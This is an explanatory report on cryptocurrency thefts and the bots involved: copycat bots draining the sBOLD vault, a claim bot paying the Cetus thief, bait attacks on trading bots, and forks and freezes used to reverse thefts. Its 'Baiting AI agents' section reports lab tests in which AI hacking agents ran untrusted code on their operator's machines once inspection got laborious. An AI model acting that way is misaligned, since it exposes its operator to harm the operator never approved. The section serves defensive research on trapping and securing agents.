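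A thief who can expect such an offer can profit more safely from an attack by taking everything, waiting, and keeping a tenth. Projects as a group would be better off if none of them paid. But once the money is gone, each project has reason to accept 90% of it back, and its users would probably want it to. The agreement cannot stop these payments, but it rewards only people who did not start the attack, and projects could adopt the same rule.

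NEAR Intents recovered everything without offering a share, but only because its threat was believable. A project that doesn't know who robbed it has less to bargain with. Cysic's offer and NEAR's threat suggest that identifying the thief quickly may save more money than offering a generous reward, and paying rescuers more doesn't help identify the thief.

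## The sBOLD vault, November 2026: copycats and the bidding for priority

On November 18, 2026, bots emptied sBOLD, a vault on Ethereum run by the asset manager K3 Capital. They took about $3.42 million in about eight minutes and paid just over half of it to have their transactions processed first. Wallets linked to the original attacker received only about 15%. When several bots copy a theft, the owners have to find more than one person, and some of the money has already gone to people who didn't steal it.

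### The vault and its flaw

Depositors gave the vault BOLD, a token meant to stay worth one dollar, and received shares in return. BOLD comes from Liquity, a lending service where borrowers put up ether or similar tokens as collateral. According to Dedaub's security audit *sBOLD* (2025), the vault was designed to earn interest and liquidation penalties from Liquity's Stability Pools. These pools use deposited BOLD to cover the debts of failed loans and receive the loans' collateral, so the vault could hold ether as well as BOLD.

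The vault left small amounts of this ether out of its share price. An attacker could therefore buy shares too cheaply, convert the ether into BOLD, which the price did include, and cash in the shares at a higher price.

The blockchain analysis firm Bitquery gave this explanation, according to CoinLab's *K3 Capital sBOLD hack* (2026), and White gives the same one. K3 blamed a failure to manage permissions when the vault converted tokens in its own report, according to Radar Digital's *Ethereum* (2026). Both explanations may be right, because if the vault let outsiders trigger the conversion, an attacker could choose when the share price rose.

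At least two firms had audited the vault. ChainSecurity found incorrect price conversions in an early version, and K3 corrected them. ChainSecurity concluded that a later version had "a good level of security," but warned that audits have limited time and cannot find every flaw. CoinLab's *K3 Capital pauses sBOLD after exploit drains about $3.42M* (2026) reports that the exploit resembled an earlier audit finding. But Bitquery did not check which version of the code K3 was using, so the resemblance does not show that K3 had failed to make a recommended fix.

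### Eight minutes

Bitquery places the main theft between 7:25:23 and 7:33:35 a.m. Eastern Time. At one block every 12 seconds, that period contains at most 42 blocks. Bitquery counted 97 transactions, an average of more than two per block.

An attacker using the flaw had to buy and cash in shares repeatedly to empty the vault, so the first transactions showed other people the method while much of the money was still there. trust__90 had given copycats the same opportunity at SushiSwap by taking 100 of about 1,800 WETH. Copycat bots also needed little money of their own, because flash loans could pay for the shares.

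It is unclear whether the bots copied pending transactions or ones that had already executed. Both were possible because the flaw stayed open for several minutes, so submitting transactions privately would have given the original attacker only a short lead.

Blockaid, a security company, announced the exploit at 7:50, about 16 minutes after the main theft had ended, and described it as still under way. Its alert differed from Bitquery's later analysis in three ways:

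- Blockaid estimated the loss at about $3.43 million and Bitquery at $3.42 million. These are two estimates of one loss, and the difference is trivial.
- Blockaid counted about 34 transactions and Bitquery 97. CoinLab describes the counts as different snapshots of the same incident. Since the two firms found almost the same loss, Blockaid probably did not miss 63 large withdrawals. It may have counted only some kinds of transaction.
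- Blockaid said that the attackers had liquidated their own loans. Bitquery looked for such liquidations and found none.

Bitquery's account is more reliable on the last point because it is based on a fuller review of the transactions. K3 had not published its own report when CoinLab compared the two accounts.

### A pause that came too late

K3 announced at 8:08 that it had paused the vault. That was almost 43 minutes after the first transaction, which fits White's figure of 40 minutes. The main theft had ended more than half an hour earlier, and nearly all the money was gone. At 8:59 Liquity said its own system was unaffected and asked users not to put more money into sBOLD.

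In 2023, SushiSwap's developers wished they had a way to pause their contract. K3 had one, but took five times as long to use it as the bots took to empty the vault. Even pausing when Blockaid issued its alert would have been too late.

Copiers caused most of the loss. The original attacker's wallets received about $520,000, so about $2.9 million went to others, at least before fees. If K3 had paused the vault after the first few transactions, most of that $2.9 million would probably have stayed in it. The published totals don't include the timing of the largest withdrawals, so we can't tell from them how much a pause after three or four minutes would have saved.

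A person on duty could hardly have acted that quickly, so K3 would have needed software that pauses the vault automatically. Software might also have warned K3 before the theft. CoinLab lists a wallet that Bitquery associates with deploying the attack code, so there was probably a contract for a detector such as LookAhead to examine. It is unclear whether the contract appeared early enough for a warning to help.

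### Who took the money, and who ended up with it

According to Bitquery figures reported by Radar Digital, one copying bot took $1.91 million, the original attacker's wallets received about $520,000, and builders received about $1.78 million. These figures add up to $4.21 million, more than the vault lost, because they overlap. The bots paid the builders out of what they had taken.

The table separates the two stages. The amounts for other copiers and for what the takers kept are calculated by subtraction from Bitquery's figures, on the assumption that the $520,000 is the amount the attacker's wallets took from the vault.

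| Stage | Recipient | Amount | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken from the vault | One copying bot | $1.91 million | 56% |
| Taken from the vault | Other copiers | about $990,000 | 29% |
| Taken from the vault | Original attacker's two wallets | about $520,000 | 15% |
| After payments for priority | Builders, and through them validators | about $1.78 million | 52% |
| After payments for priority | The attacker and all copiers | about $1.64 million | 48% |

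Bitquery attributes the second wallet to the attacker because the first had sent it money. This is good evidence that the same party controlled both, but it is not proof. The attacker could also have used wallets that Bitquery did not connect to the first, in which case the true share would be higher than 15%.

The largest copier took $1.91 million from the vault, nearly four times the $520,000 that the original attacker received. Radar Digital reports that the copier spent a large part of its $1.91 million on priority, but doesn't give the amount. If the copiers paid all $1.78 million in fees, they kept only about $1.1 million between them, and the largest might have been left with more or less than the original attacker received.

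The bots bid against each other for priority, paying 44 ETH in one block, about $77,000 at that day's price. They paid builders roughly 1,000 ETH in total. If no block brought in more than 44 ETH, the payments were spread over more than 20 blocks, so the bots were competing through much of the eight minutes.

At SushiSwap, one bot had paid 678 ETH for priority in a single transaction. The sBOLD bots made smaller payments, probably because each withdrawal gave them only part of the vault's money, but together these payments came to 52% of the loss. The share was about 44.5% at SushiSwap and about 80% in the $3,000 bait test. Yoink, which probably had few rivals, had paid less than 1% of a larger sum for priority two months earlier.

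### Why the builders' income was not their profit

Radar Digital's headline correctly says that builders received more than the original attacker. But according to K3's report, the builders passed practically all of that money on to the addresses where validators collect their fees.

Competition between builders limits how much of the bots' payments they can keep. Flashbots' *Post mortem* (2023) describes builders as competing in an open market to create the most valuable block. Suppose that bots offer 44 ETH for priority and two builders have the same transactions. A builder that tries to keep 10 ETH can offer the validator only 34, and loses to a rival that offers 43. If only one builder has the transactions, it can keep more. Titan built most of the blocks that contained the largest copier's transactions, so it may have been able to keep more, but K3's finding suggests that it kept little.

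There is also no evidence that builders or validators deliberately took part in the theft. Validators normally sign blocks without seeing their contents, and those who received the $1.78 million did so because their turn came up that morning.

This makes the money hard to recover. K3 could ask Titan to help trace the payments, but Titan cannot return money it no longer has. The recipients may be companies, individuals or staking pools, and a pool may already have shared the money among its users. One large operator can run many validators, so there may be fewer recipients than blocks. Still, the payments at sBOLD came from many more blocks than those at SushiSwap, where Sushi failed to recover even the 40 ETH in Lido's treasury.

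A builder could have refused to include the bots' transactions, or included them and set the proceeds aside for the vault's owners. Either way, it would have had to recognize the theft within seconds and risk losing the block to a less scrupulous builder. Builders pass on most of what they receive, so they have little money from the incident to compensate anyone with.

### What K3 can hope to recover

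K3 offered people a reward of 15% of whatever they return. It plans to convert the recovered money into BOLD and distribute it among the affected depositors. White sums up most of the plan as "ask the attackers nicely to return the funds" and expects depositors to receive far less than they put in.

If the original attacker and every copier cooperated, they could return at most about $1.64 million, unless validators gave up their fees or the bots' operators added money of their own. After a 15% reward, depositors would get about $1.39 million, or 41% of the loss.

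The offer sensibly ties the reward to the amount returned, so an operator who spent most of the takings on fees can return the rest and still earn something. If the offer required the full amount, that operator would have to make up the difference, and few would agree to that. But an operator who doesn't expect to be found has little reason to give up all of their remaining money for 15% of it.

Neither Radar Digital nor White reports that any money was returned. On the day of the theft, CoinLab found no confirmed recovery, and Bitquery had already traced some transfers into THORChain and Maya Protocol, two services for exchanging tokens between blockchains. Someone who meant to return the money would have had no obvious reason to send it there. Some of these exchanges ended in refunds, however, so the transfers alone do not prove that the sender moved the tokens out of reach.

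The bot that took $1.91 million offers the most promising chance of recovering funds, because its operator may still hold more of the money than anyone else and may run an established business, as c0ffeebabe.eth's operator appeared to. The operators at Curve and Ronin returned everything, but even a willing operator here could return the full amount only by covering the bot's bids for priority with their own money.

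### Nomad, August 2022: copying by hand

The attack on the Nomad bridge four years earlier also began with one theft that others copied, but many of the copiers were people. A faulty upgrade had made the bridge accept withdrawals it should have rejected. Someone who saw a successful theft could copy the transaction and substitute their own address without understanding the flaw.

Sigma Prime, a security company, puts the total stolen from Nomad at $190 million, slightly above the Security Alliance's figure, and counts over 300 copycats. There may have been fewer people, since one person can use several addresses. The first exploiter got about $36 million, and the copiers got between $100 and $10 million each. The fastest bots made the largest individual gains from copying, so the theft was only partly done by hand.

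| | Nomad, 2022 | sBOLD, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total taken | about $190 million | about $3.42 million |
| Duration | Hours | About eight minutes |
| Copiers | Over 300 | Several bots |
| First attacker's share | about 19% | about 15% |
| Largest copier's share, before fees | about 5% | 56% |
| Returned | About a fifth | None reported |

At sBOLD, a single copier took more from the vault than the person who started the theft. Sigma Prime uses Nomad to argue that the original exploiter often isn't the biggest winner. But by its own figures, no single copier at Nomad took more than the original exploiter, since none got more than $10 million. The copiers took more only as a group, with roughly $154 million between them.

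The first attacker took a similar share of the money in both cases. Hundreds of people divided the rest at Nomad, while one bot took most of it at sBOLD. A person copying a transaction by hand can take some of the money if the theft lasts for hours. In eight minutes, that person would have to notice the theft, work out how to repeat it and outbid software that was already repeating it.

Automation was probably not the only reason for the difference. Nomad held more than 50 times as much money, and a smaller balance usually takes less time to empty. Nomad's flaw was also unusually easy for people to copy, while the sBOLD exploit needed flash loans and repeated trades. Two cases are too few to separate these causes, but the speed of the bots at SushiSwap in 2023 suggests that automation accounts for much of the difference.

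The shorter time also limits who can help. At Nomad, people who meant to return the money could still join in after the theft became public. The sBOLD theft was over before Blockaid's alert, so only a rescuer whose software was already running could have helped.

Having one main copier could make recovery easier, because K3 has fewer people to find and persuade than Nomad did. But the bidding made recovery harder, because more than half of the money had gone to validators within eight minutes. Nomad's copiers worked over several hours and probably had less need to bid against each other in every block, and those who wanted to return the money still had most of it.

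## Bots that were misled or served the wrong party

The bots that emptied sBOLD did what their operators wanted, but other bots have followed their instructions just as exactly and harmed their operators or helped a thief. In October 2026, a bot that completes forgotten withdrawals delivered about $392,000 in stolen funds to the thief because it lacked information that was easy to find. Four months earlier, an attacker had prepared false information that lured one of Ethereum's most active trading bots into giving away millions of dollars.

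### A forgotten withdrawal, delivered to a thief

The withdrawal bot, lostandfound.eth, looks for transfers that people have started but not finished, completes them, and asks the recipients for a 5–10% tip. On October 16, 2026, it completed eight withdrawals from Sui Bridge, which moves tokens between the Ethereum and Sui blockchains. All eight went to the thief who had robbed Cetus, an exchange on Sui, in May 2025. The security researchers SigIntZero and PandaSecurity published the first reconstructions, and Onchain Diary's *Sui Bridge Claim Bot Paid the Cetus Hacker $392K* checked the transactions and amounts against Ethereum's public records.

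The Cetus theft affected more than $220 million, of which about $162 million was soon frozen on Sui, according to Blockworks' *Sui shares details on $220M Cetus exploit, vows to step up security*. The freeze did not cover the money in these withdrawals because the thief had already sent it toward Ethereum on the day of the theft. The thief made ten such transfers, collected a small one, and left the other nine uncollected for 17 months.

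They could wait that long because a withdrawal from Sui to Ethereum has two stages. The bridge holds ether and other tokens in a contract on Ethereum and issues matching tokens on Sui. To withdraw, a user gives up the tokens on Sui, and Sui's validators sign a message approving the payment. According to Sui's description of the bridge, the user must then submit a separate claim on Ethereum with the validators' signatures attached. Transfers from Ethereum to Sui finish automatically.

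Anyone can submit the claim. The contract checks that enough validators have signed the message, then pays the address written in it, regardless of who sent the transaction.

The bot could not keep the money or send it to Cetus's users. Its operator could only decide whether to submit each claim. This arrangement is safer than the flawed contracts that thieves and rescuers raced to empty, because a generalized front-runner would gain nothing by copying a claim. It is also why lostandfound.eth has to ask for tips.

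The bridge lets no more than $7 million leave for Ethereum in 24 hours, according to Sui's *Bridging Tokens*. This limit could not have stopped the eight withdrawals, because they totaled less than 6% of it and it applies regardless of who receives the money.

### What the operator could have checked

All eight claims named the same sender on Sui and the same recipient on Ethereum. Public analyses had linked the recipient's address to the Cetus thief since May 2025. Checking each recipient against a list of known thieves' addresses would probably have stopped the payments.

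Apparently the bot made no such comparison. It sent three batches of claims within 36 seconds. The first completed 15 old transfers, five of which belonged to the thief and most of the rest to ordinary users, who benefited. The thief's claims did not differ in form from the others.

The bot then asked the thief for a tip. The tokens were 86 ETH, 109,000 USDT (a dollar-backed token) and 0.9 WBTC (a token backed by bitcoin). Those amounts are certain, but the $392,000 figure is an estimate from a message in which the operator valued the tokens at the time of the claims. When others pointed out who had received the money, the operator apparently accepted the criticism, replying "You're Right, Our Mistake", according to Onchain Diary.

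Tether, which issues USDT, had blocked the receiving address by October 20. This froze the 109,000 USDT, about 28% of the total. According to Onchain Diary, no issuer can freeze the ETH or the WBTC, so the thief could still move roughly $283,000.

The damage the bot did is harder to judge. It only delivered money that the bridge had already approved for the thief, who could have claimed it at any time. The thief may have forgotten about the money or thought that collecting it would attract attention.

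But the delivery did remove a chance to stop the payments. Sui's validators operate and govern the bridge, and they had already frozen the thief's accounts. They had 17 months to look for the thief's unfinished withdrawals, though it is unclear whether the bridge's rules would have let them cancel a message they had signed. Once the money was in the thief's account, the validators had no control over it.

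The delivery may even have helped with the USDT. While those tokens were in the bridge's contract, they were mixed with other users' money, and Tether could hardly have frozen them without freezing everyone else's. Once they were in the thief's own account, Tether could freeze them alone. But this was luck, because the thief had time to exchange the tokens before Tether acted.

If the bot had wrongly skipped an honest user's claim, the user could still have made it later, and the operator would have lost only a tip. Completing a thief's claim, however, could not be undone. The operator could therefore reasonably have skipped every claim that raised any doubt, even if most of the doubts turned out to be unfounded. A list of known thieves' addresses would still miss thieves whom nobody has identified, but this thief's address had been identified more than a year earlier.

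### The trading bot that approved its attacker

In June 2026, someone took between $7.5 million and $15 million from jaredfromsubway.eth, a bot that had carried out sandwich attacks on Ethereum traders since early 2023. According to estimates in *Главный криптопаразит попал в ловушку*, a Russian-language report (Antipov, 2026), the bot accounted for about 70% of the 60,000 to 90,000 sandwich attacks each month between November 2024 and October 2025.

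Blockaid, the company that later raised the alarm at sBOLD, found that the attacker had studied how the bot chose its trades, rather than relying on ordinary phishing or a simple coding error. Over several weeks, the attacker created fake tokens and fake trading pools that looked like profitable opportunities. To trade through them, the bot gave the attacker's contracts permission to spend its tokens.

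At first, each trade used up the permission that came with it, leaving the attacker nothing to exploit. Later trades left the permission open, and the attacker used it to take the bot's WETH and two dollar-backed tokens. Jaredfromsubway.eth had given these permissions directly to the attacker, whereas users of Bancor and SushiSwap who had lost money through similar permissions had given them to real exchanges whose contracts contained mistakes.

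The bot assumed that any trade that looked profitable was genuine and that the contracts involved were safe. Both assumptions usually hold on established exchanges. But anyone can create a token or trading pool on a permissionless network, so an opponent could supply everything the bot examined.

The two loss figures are hard to reconcile. CoinDesk's headline on June 21 put the loss at $7.5 million. Two days later, Antipov put it at more than $15 million and linked to a post by an account called jaredsmev. Antipov also cited CoinDesk's report when saying that some of the money had gone to Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency comes from, but did not explain why the totals differed. The higher figure may include more of the bot's contracts, or withdrawals that the first reports missed. It is safest to treat $7.5 million as the minimum and $15 million as a later claim that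 may be more complete.

Either figure is large for this kind of theft. *MEV Is a Trap and the Smartest Bots Are the Prey*, a post about joint research with Kaihua Qin, Aviv Yaish and Fan Zhang, examines cases in which an attacker creates a false opportunity to rob the bot that pursues it. The researchers found losses of at least $2.76 million from 2021 to 2025. The theft from jaredfromsubway.eth was at least 2.7 times that total.

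Trading bots attract such attacks because they keep large balances ready to spend and have to interact with strangers' contracts. Their operators also save money by checking less. According to the post, a thorough check on which contract is calling the bot uses about 450 gas, while an unreliable one uses 8. Every Ethereum transaction uses at least 21,000 gas, so the thorough check would add about 2% at most. An operator who makes tens of thousands of trades a month against close rivals might still decide to save that 2%, although one successful attack can cost far more than years of such savings.

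The post advises operators to simulate each trade first and compare the bot's balances before and after. This might not have been enough to protect jaredfromsubway.eth, because an open permission does not change any balance until someone uses it. A simulation could have shown a small profit and no loss, so the operator would also have had to check whether the trade left any permissions open. Keeping less money in the contracts that made the trades would have limited the loss even if every check had failed.

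### Missing information and planted information

All the information that lostandfound.eth processed was true. The signatures were valid, the amounts were correct, and the bridge's rules entitled the recipient to the money. Nobody had tried to deceive the bot. But the recipient was a thief, a fact that was missing from the transaction and that the bot's operator could have supplied from public sources.

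Generalized front-runners such as Yoink have the same limitation, but their operators can correct the result by returning the money. The operator of lostandfound.eth could not do this because the bot had never held the money.

More information of the same kind would not have helped jaredfromsubway.eth, because the attacker controlled the tokens, pools and contracts and could have made more of them look convincing. The attacker also had weeks to watch how the bot responded and adjust the bait. The harmless early trades may have made the later ones look safer to anyone judging by past results.

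The two problems therefore need different remedies. A list of known thieves would probably have stopped the claim bot, and the Cetus thief was not trying to evade one. But an opponent who knows that a trading bot checks a list will use a new address. A bot can guard against deception by requiring evidence that the opponent cannot easily produce, such as a token's long trading history with many independent users. It also needs a limit on how much it can lose if that evidence is wrong.

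The line between being misled and serving the wrong party is not always sharp. If thieves learn that claim bots will collect their money without checking where it came from, they may start leaving withdrawals for the bots on purpose, so that somebody else's address appears as the sender of the transaction. A check that is good enough to catch accidents would then also have to withstand deliberate attempts to defeat it.

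### The Peraire-Bueno case

Deceiving a bot may also be a crime, and American prosecutors tried to establish this in their case against the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno. The indictment, made public in New York in May 2024, accused them of taking about $25 million from the operators of sandwich bots in April 2023. They allegedly planned the theft for months and carried it out in about 12 seconds.

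Prosecutors alleged that the brothers, who ran validators, first used bait transactions to attract the bots, which offered to buy certain tokens ahead of the expected trades. According to the indictment, the brothers then sent a relay a false signature, which caused it to release a block's contents too early. They altered the block so that the bots' purchases went through but their planned sales did not, leaving the bots' operators with tokens they could hardly sell.

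The charges were wire fraud and conspiracy to commit wire fraud and money laundering. Wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money by deception and an intent to defraud. The prosecution called the plan a bait and switch. The defense answered that the brothers had outplayed aggressive traders in a market where everyone used such tactics, and had made no false promises to the people who lost money.

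The first trial ended in a mistrial in November 2025 because the jury could not agree on a verdict. In November 2026, the judge acquitted the brothers.

The case was difficult partly because no person read the bait transactions or the signature before the money moved. Fraud law developed around people who believe a false statement and act on it, and software has no beliefs. A prosecutor can reply that the operators were deceived through their bots, which they had programmed to rely on certain signals. But a real offer to trade is not obviously a false statement, even if the person making it hopes a bot will respond badly. The signature is more plausibly a false statement, but it went to the relay, not to the traders.

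The acquittal clears the brothers of the crimes charged, but deceiving a bot could still be illegal in other cases. Prosecutors must prove every element of an offense, including intent, so an acquittal on one set of facts does not necessarily decide how the law treats another. A trial judge's ruling also does not bind other courts, and people who lose money can bring civil claims, which require less proof than criminal charges.

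The attack on jaredfromsubway.eth was also different. The attacker took the money using permissions the bot itself had granted, and did not need to interfere with a relay or rearrange a block. A defendant could argue that the bot had consented. A prosecutor could argue that the attacker obtained that consent with fake tokens made for the purpose, which look more like false statements than an ordinary offer to trade does. The Peraire-Bueno acquittal does not settle which argument should win.

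A prosecution that began in 2024 over events in 2023 ended in 2026 without a conviction, even though prosecutors had named suspects and could trace the money. The threat of criminal charges therefore gives little protection to operators whose bots can lose their whole balance in seconds.

### Baiting AI agents

The bots in these cases followed fixed rules, so an attacker who worked out the rules could predict what they would do. An AI agent can consider whether something unfamiliar makes sense, but experiments with AI hacking agents suggest that this protects it from bait less than one would hope.

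In November 2026, a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of an American venture capital firm, showed that AI hacking agents can be led to run an untrusted program on their own operator's machine if the program appears necessary to reach their target. According to Basis Desk's *a16z Crypto Traps AI Hacking Agents With Malicious Code* (2026), the agents ran the program in nearly all of about 100 laboratory trials when it was hard to inspect, but in fewer than 10% when it was not.

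The agents usually avoided the program when they could easily see what it was, but when inspection became difficult, they went ahead without knowing instead of giving up on the target. The researcher's explanation, according to Basis Desk, is that training encourages shortcuts by rewarding these models for completing tasks.

Other teams found much the same with ARTEX, an open-source security-testing agent that criminals have also adopted. *ARTEX Honeypots* (David, 2026) describes seven traps built by the security firm NebuSec. Six of them got the agent to run NebuSec's code in 33 of 36 attempts, and the seventh succeeded in all eight. David warns against treating these laboratory figures as a real-world success rate, since operators may use different models or settings.

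A test by the Danish firm Baldur is closer to the case of jaredfromsubway.eth, because the researchers adjusted their bait after the first version failed. Landymore (2026) reports in *You Know the Fearsome AI Hacker That’s Terrorizing the World Right Now?* that the agent took an interest in the bait but soon recognized a possible trap. The researchers then made the file much more laborious to check, and the agent ran it without finishing the check. An operator who had seen only the first attempt might have concluded that the agent could protect itself from such traps.

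These researchers wanted to stop intruders. In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky had already proposed using deception to detect, delay or disable AI attackers. But a thief could use the same kind of bait to fool an honest agent that has to handle strangers' files or contracts.

The agents in these tests had enough information to stop, but their doubts did not change the outcome. They knew that they had not been able to inspect the program or, in Baldur's test, had already treated the bait as suspicious. The claim bot, by contrast, had no sign that anything was wrong, and the trading bot's rules apparently gave it no way to register a doubt. For agents like those in the tests, an operator could make an unfinished check always block the action, regardless of the agent's judgment.

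As a more general precaution, David recommends running each task in a disposable sandbox (an isolated environment) that contains no secrets and has restricted network access. If the agent then runs a malicious program, the operator can delete the sandbox and start again. This works less well for an agent that handles money on a blockchain, because the agent needs some way to authorize payments and deleting the sandbox does not reverse a payment already sent.

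## Attempts to stop or reverse a theft after the fact

A completed transfer on a blockchain is normally permanent, but people have sometimes undone one. A company that issues a token can often freeze it, the owner of a contract may be able to pause it, and the people who run a network can agree to change its records. These measures take time, which thieves use to move the money out of reach.

### The DAO, 2016

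The best-known reversal followed a theft from The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum. People bought its tokens with ether and were to vote on which projects the fund would finance. According to a 2017 report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, The DAO raised about 12 million ether, worth about $150 million, between April 30 and May 28, 2016. That was roughly 14% of all the ether in existence.

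On June 17, an attacker began to exploit a flaw in how the contract paid members who wanted to leave. The contract sent a member's ether before updating its record of what it owed them, so the attacker could collect the same share repeatedly. The attacker took about 3.6 million ETH, worth roughly $60 million.

But the attacker couldn't spend the stolen ether yet. It had gone from The DAO into a new fund with the same rules, known as a child DAO, which could not pay anything out for its first 27 days. After that, any payment required a proposal and at least another two weeks of debate. The designers had meant these waits to give members time to join a new fund and discuss its plans, but the waits also gave everyone else more than a month to respond to the theft.

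Most of The DAO's ether was still in the original contract, which nobody could pause or repair. A group of developers and volunteers, later known as the Robin Hood Group, prepared to use the same flaw to rescue it. On June 21, after other people had started smaller copies of the attack, the group moved about 7.2 million ETH, twice what the thief had taken, into child DAOs of its own. However, these child DAOs had the same flaw and waiting periods, so the group could not return the money immediately or be sure of keeping it safe.

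Ethereum's developers first proposed a soft fork, in which miners would refuse any transaction that moved ether out of The DAO or its child DAOs. Shortly before it was due to take effect, researchers found that it would leave miners open to attack. Miners would have to run a transaction to find out whether it touched the blocked ether, and could not charge a fee if they then refused it. Anyone could therefore have made miners do large amounts of useless work without paying fees, so the developers dropped the plan.

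They turned to a hard fork, a change of rules that older software does not accept. On July 20, the new software moved about 12 million ETH from The DAO and its children into a contract that paid token holders 1 ETH for every 100 tokens. The fork left every other transaction since June unchanged. This was possible because the thief had not yet passed the stolen ether on. If the thief had already sold it, reversing the theft would have meant taking the ether from the buyers.

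About 85% of the mining power followed the new rules at first. A minority kept the old ones, and their version of the network survives as Ethereum Classic. Everyone who had owned ether before the split owned the same amount on both networks. Ethereum Classic did not reverse the theft, so the thief kept 3.6 million of its coins, worth several million dollars once exchanges began to trade them.

### Was the fork justified?

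Opponents of the fork pointed out that The DAO's terms made its code the final authority, above any description of what the code was supposed to do. On this view, the attacker had used the contract as written, and the investors had accepted that risk. A broader objection was that if a majority can take back a payment it disapproves of, every payment depends on the majority's approval. Governments and victims of other thefts could then demand reversals too.

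The decision also involved conflicts of interest. Several prominent Ethereum developers, including the network's co-founder Vitalik Buterin, had served as The DAO's curators, who checked the addresses it could pay. In an informal vote weighted by ether holdings, 87% of the vote favored the fork, but the voters held only about 5.5% of all ether.

Supporters answered that the investors had never agreed to let a stranger take their money, whatever the code allowed. They also worried about leaving more than 4% of all ether with a thief, because Ethereum's developers already planned to replace miners with validators, whose influence would depend on how much ether they held. Their best argument was that the fork took money only from the thief, and that people who objected could keep using the old network, as some did.

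Later events partly support both sides. In November 2017, a user accidentally disabled code shared by wallets made by the company Parity, locking more than 513,000 ETH. A proposal to restore the money lost an ether-weighted vote in 2018, with about 55% against, and the developers never adopted it. So the fork did not make reversals routine on Ethereum. But Parity's users had done nothing wrong either, and an opponent of the fork could say The DAO's investors got their money back only because so many influential people had invested.

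In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion, mostly in ether, from the exchange Bybit, and some people again called for Ethereum to reverse a theft. Tim Beiko, who coordinated meetings of Ethereum's developers, explained that the 2016 remedy would not work because Bybit's thieves could move the stolen ether at once, and many other people's transactions would soon depend on it. In 2016, the DAO's waiting periods had kept the stolen ether in one place for a month.

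A smaller network, Gnosis Chain, did repeat the remedy. In November 2025, thieves took more than $120 million from the exchange Balancer across several blockchains, including Gnosis Chain. Validators there blocked the thieves' account, and in December a hard fork recovered about $9.4 million from it.

### Cetus: moving money without the thief's signature

The process was much quicker on Sui. On May 22, 2025, a thief robbed the exchange Cetus by exploiting an arithmetic error in the code that calculated how much traders had deposited. Estimates of the loss range from about $220 million to more than $230 million. Sui's validators froze accounts holding about $162 million within hours, according to Onchain Diary.

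Validators on Sui blocked the thief by refusing to process the thief's transactions. A transaction on Sui needs approval from validators with more than two-thirds of the staked tokens, the deposits that give validators their voting power. Validators with a little over a third can therefore block an account on their own, without changing any records.

A freeze kept the money from the thief but did not return it to its owners. Returning it required an upgrade that let a designated address act as if it had the thief's signature. Validators and people who had staked tokens with them voted on the upgrade, and about 91% of the stake was in favor by May 29, a week after the theft. The upgrade then moved the money to an account controlled jointly by Cetus, the Sui Foundation and a security firm.

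Roughly $60 million had already left for Ethereum, where Sui's validators had no power. Cetus used its own reserves and a loan from the Sui Foundation to cover most of the shortfall, and its users eventually got back nearly everything. The thief kept the money that had reached Ethereum, apart from anything that issuers later froze. The freeze also did not cover the unfinished bridge withdrawals that a claim bot completed 17 months later.

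Like The DAO fork, the Cetus recovery overrode the network's normal rule that only the holder of a key can move an account's money. Sui's vote had a much clearer result than Ethereum's, and nobody kept a rival version of Sui running. But the recovery also showed that a little over a hundred validators could freeze an account within hours. They used this power against an obvious theft, and if a court or government later asked them to use it in a less obvious case, they could no longer truthfully say that freezing an account was impossible.

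### Money that has left the network

Validators can also halt a whole network. In October 2022, an attacker exploited a bridge on BNB Smart Chain to create 2 million BNB, the network's currency, worth about $570 million. Validators halted the network for about eight hours, and only around $100 million left it. The attacker could not easily sell or move such a large amount quickly, so the halt came early enough to save most of it.

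Hydration, a network for lending and trading, had less success in December 2026. An attacker forged a price update that made a small deposit appear worth billions of dollars, then borrowed against it. White puts the loss at about $2.23 million and reports that the attacker moved 361 ETH and 1.35 million apyUSD, a dollar-based token, to Ethereum. If each apyUSD was worth about a dollar, the transfers totaled roughly $1.9 million, or 86% of the loss. Hydration paused its network, which could prevent further borrowing but could not freeze the assets already on Ethereum. It also offered the attacker a 10% reward for returning the money.

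The September 2026 theft from Liquid was much larger. Liquid is a network built alongside Bitcoin. Its users hold tokens backed by real bitcoin, which a group of companies called the Liquid Federation keeps in reserve. Attackers exploited a flaw in Liquid's software, Elements, and withdrew nearly 4,000 BTC, worth roughly $320 million. The federation could not freeze the bitcoin once it had left the reserve.

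The attackers nevertheless returned about 3,400 BTC, or 85%. According to Whale Alert's *Liquid Network peg-outs remain frozen 35 days after Elements exploit* (2026), they still held 598.5 BTC on October 11, worth about $49.7 million. This is close to 15% of the total, so they may have chosen it as their own reward, though it is unclear whether anyone had agreed to that. As at NEAR Intents, the holders returned most of the money without being technically forced to.

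The federation had power over its own users, and it suspended redemptions, so people with Liquid's tokens could not exchange them for bitcoin. On October 11, 35 days after the theft, redemptions were still suspended, an outside security audit was under way, and there was no date for reopening. The suspension protected the remaining bitcoin in case the flaw could still be exploited, but it kept honest users waiting longer than The DAO's investors had waited for their fork.

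Reopening quickly at full value would also have forced users to race each other to redeem their tokens. Whale Alert lists a Bitcoin.com report whose headline gives the reserve as 86% of what the tokens represent. The first 86% of tokens redeemed would therefore have emptied the reserve, leaving nothing for the holders of the other 14%. The federation could avoid this by replacing the missing bitcoin or reducing every payment by the same percentage, but it had to keep redemptions closed until it decided.

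### Who can intervene, and how quickly

The power to stop or reverse a transfer belongs to different people depending on where the money is and what form it takes:

| Power | Who holds it | Time needed | What it cannot reach | What users have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing a token | The token's issuer | Minutes to days | Ether, bitcoin and other assets without an issuer | One company's judgment |
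| Pausing a contract | The contract's owner | Seconds if automatic, often much longer by hand | Money that has left the contract | That the owner will not trap users' money or lose the key |
| Freezing an account or halting a network | Validators, or a council with emergency powers | Hours to days | Money on other networks | That a small group will act only in clear cases |
| Changing the records | Validators and users who adopt new software | A week at Cetus, 33 days at The DAO | Money that has mixed with other people's | That the majority will respect ownership |

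Issuers can freeze tokens quickly because a single company decides, but a thief can escape a freeze by exchanging the tokens for ether. A freeze can also take effect too late. AMLBot, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated in 2025 that people had moved about $78 million in USDT after Tether began blocking their addresses but before the blocks took effect. Tether required more than one approval, which protects users against a mistake or a dishonest employee but gives the target time to move the funds.

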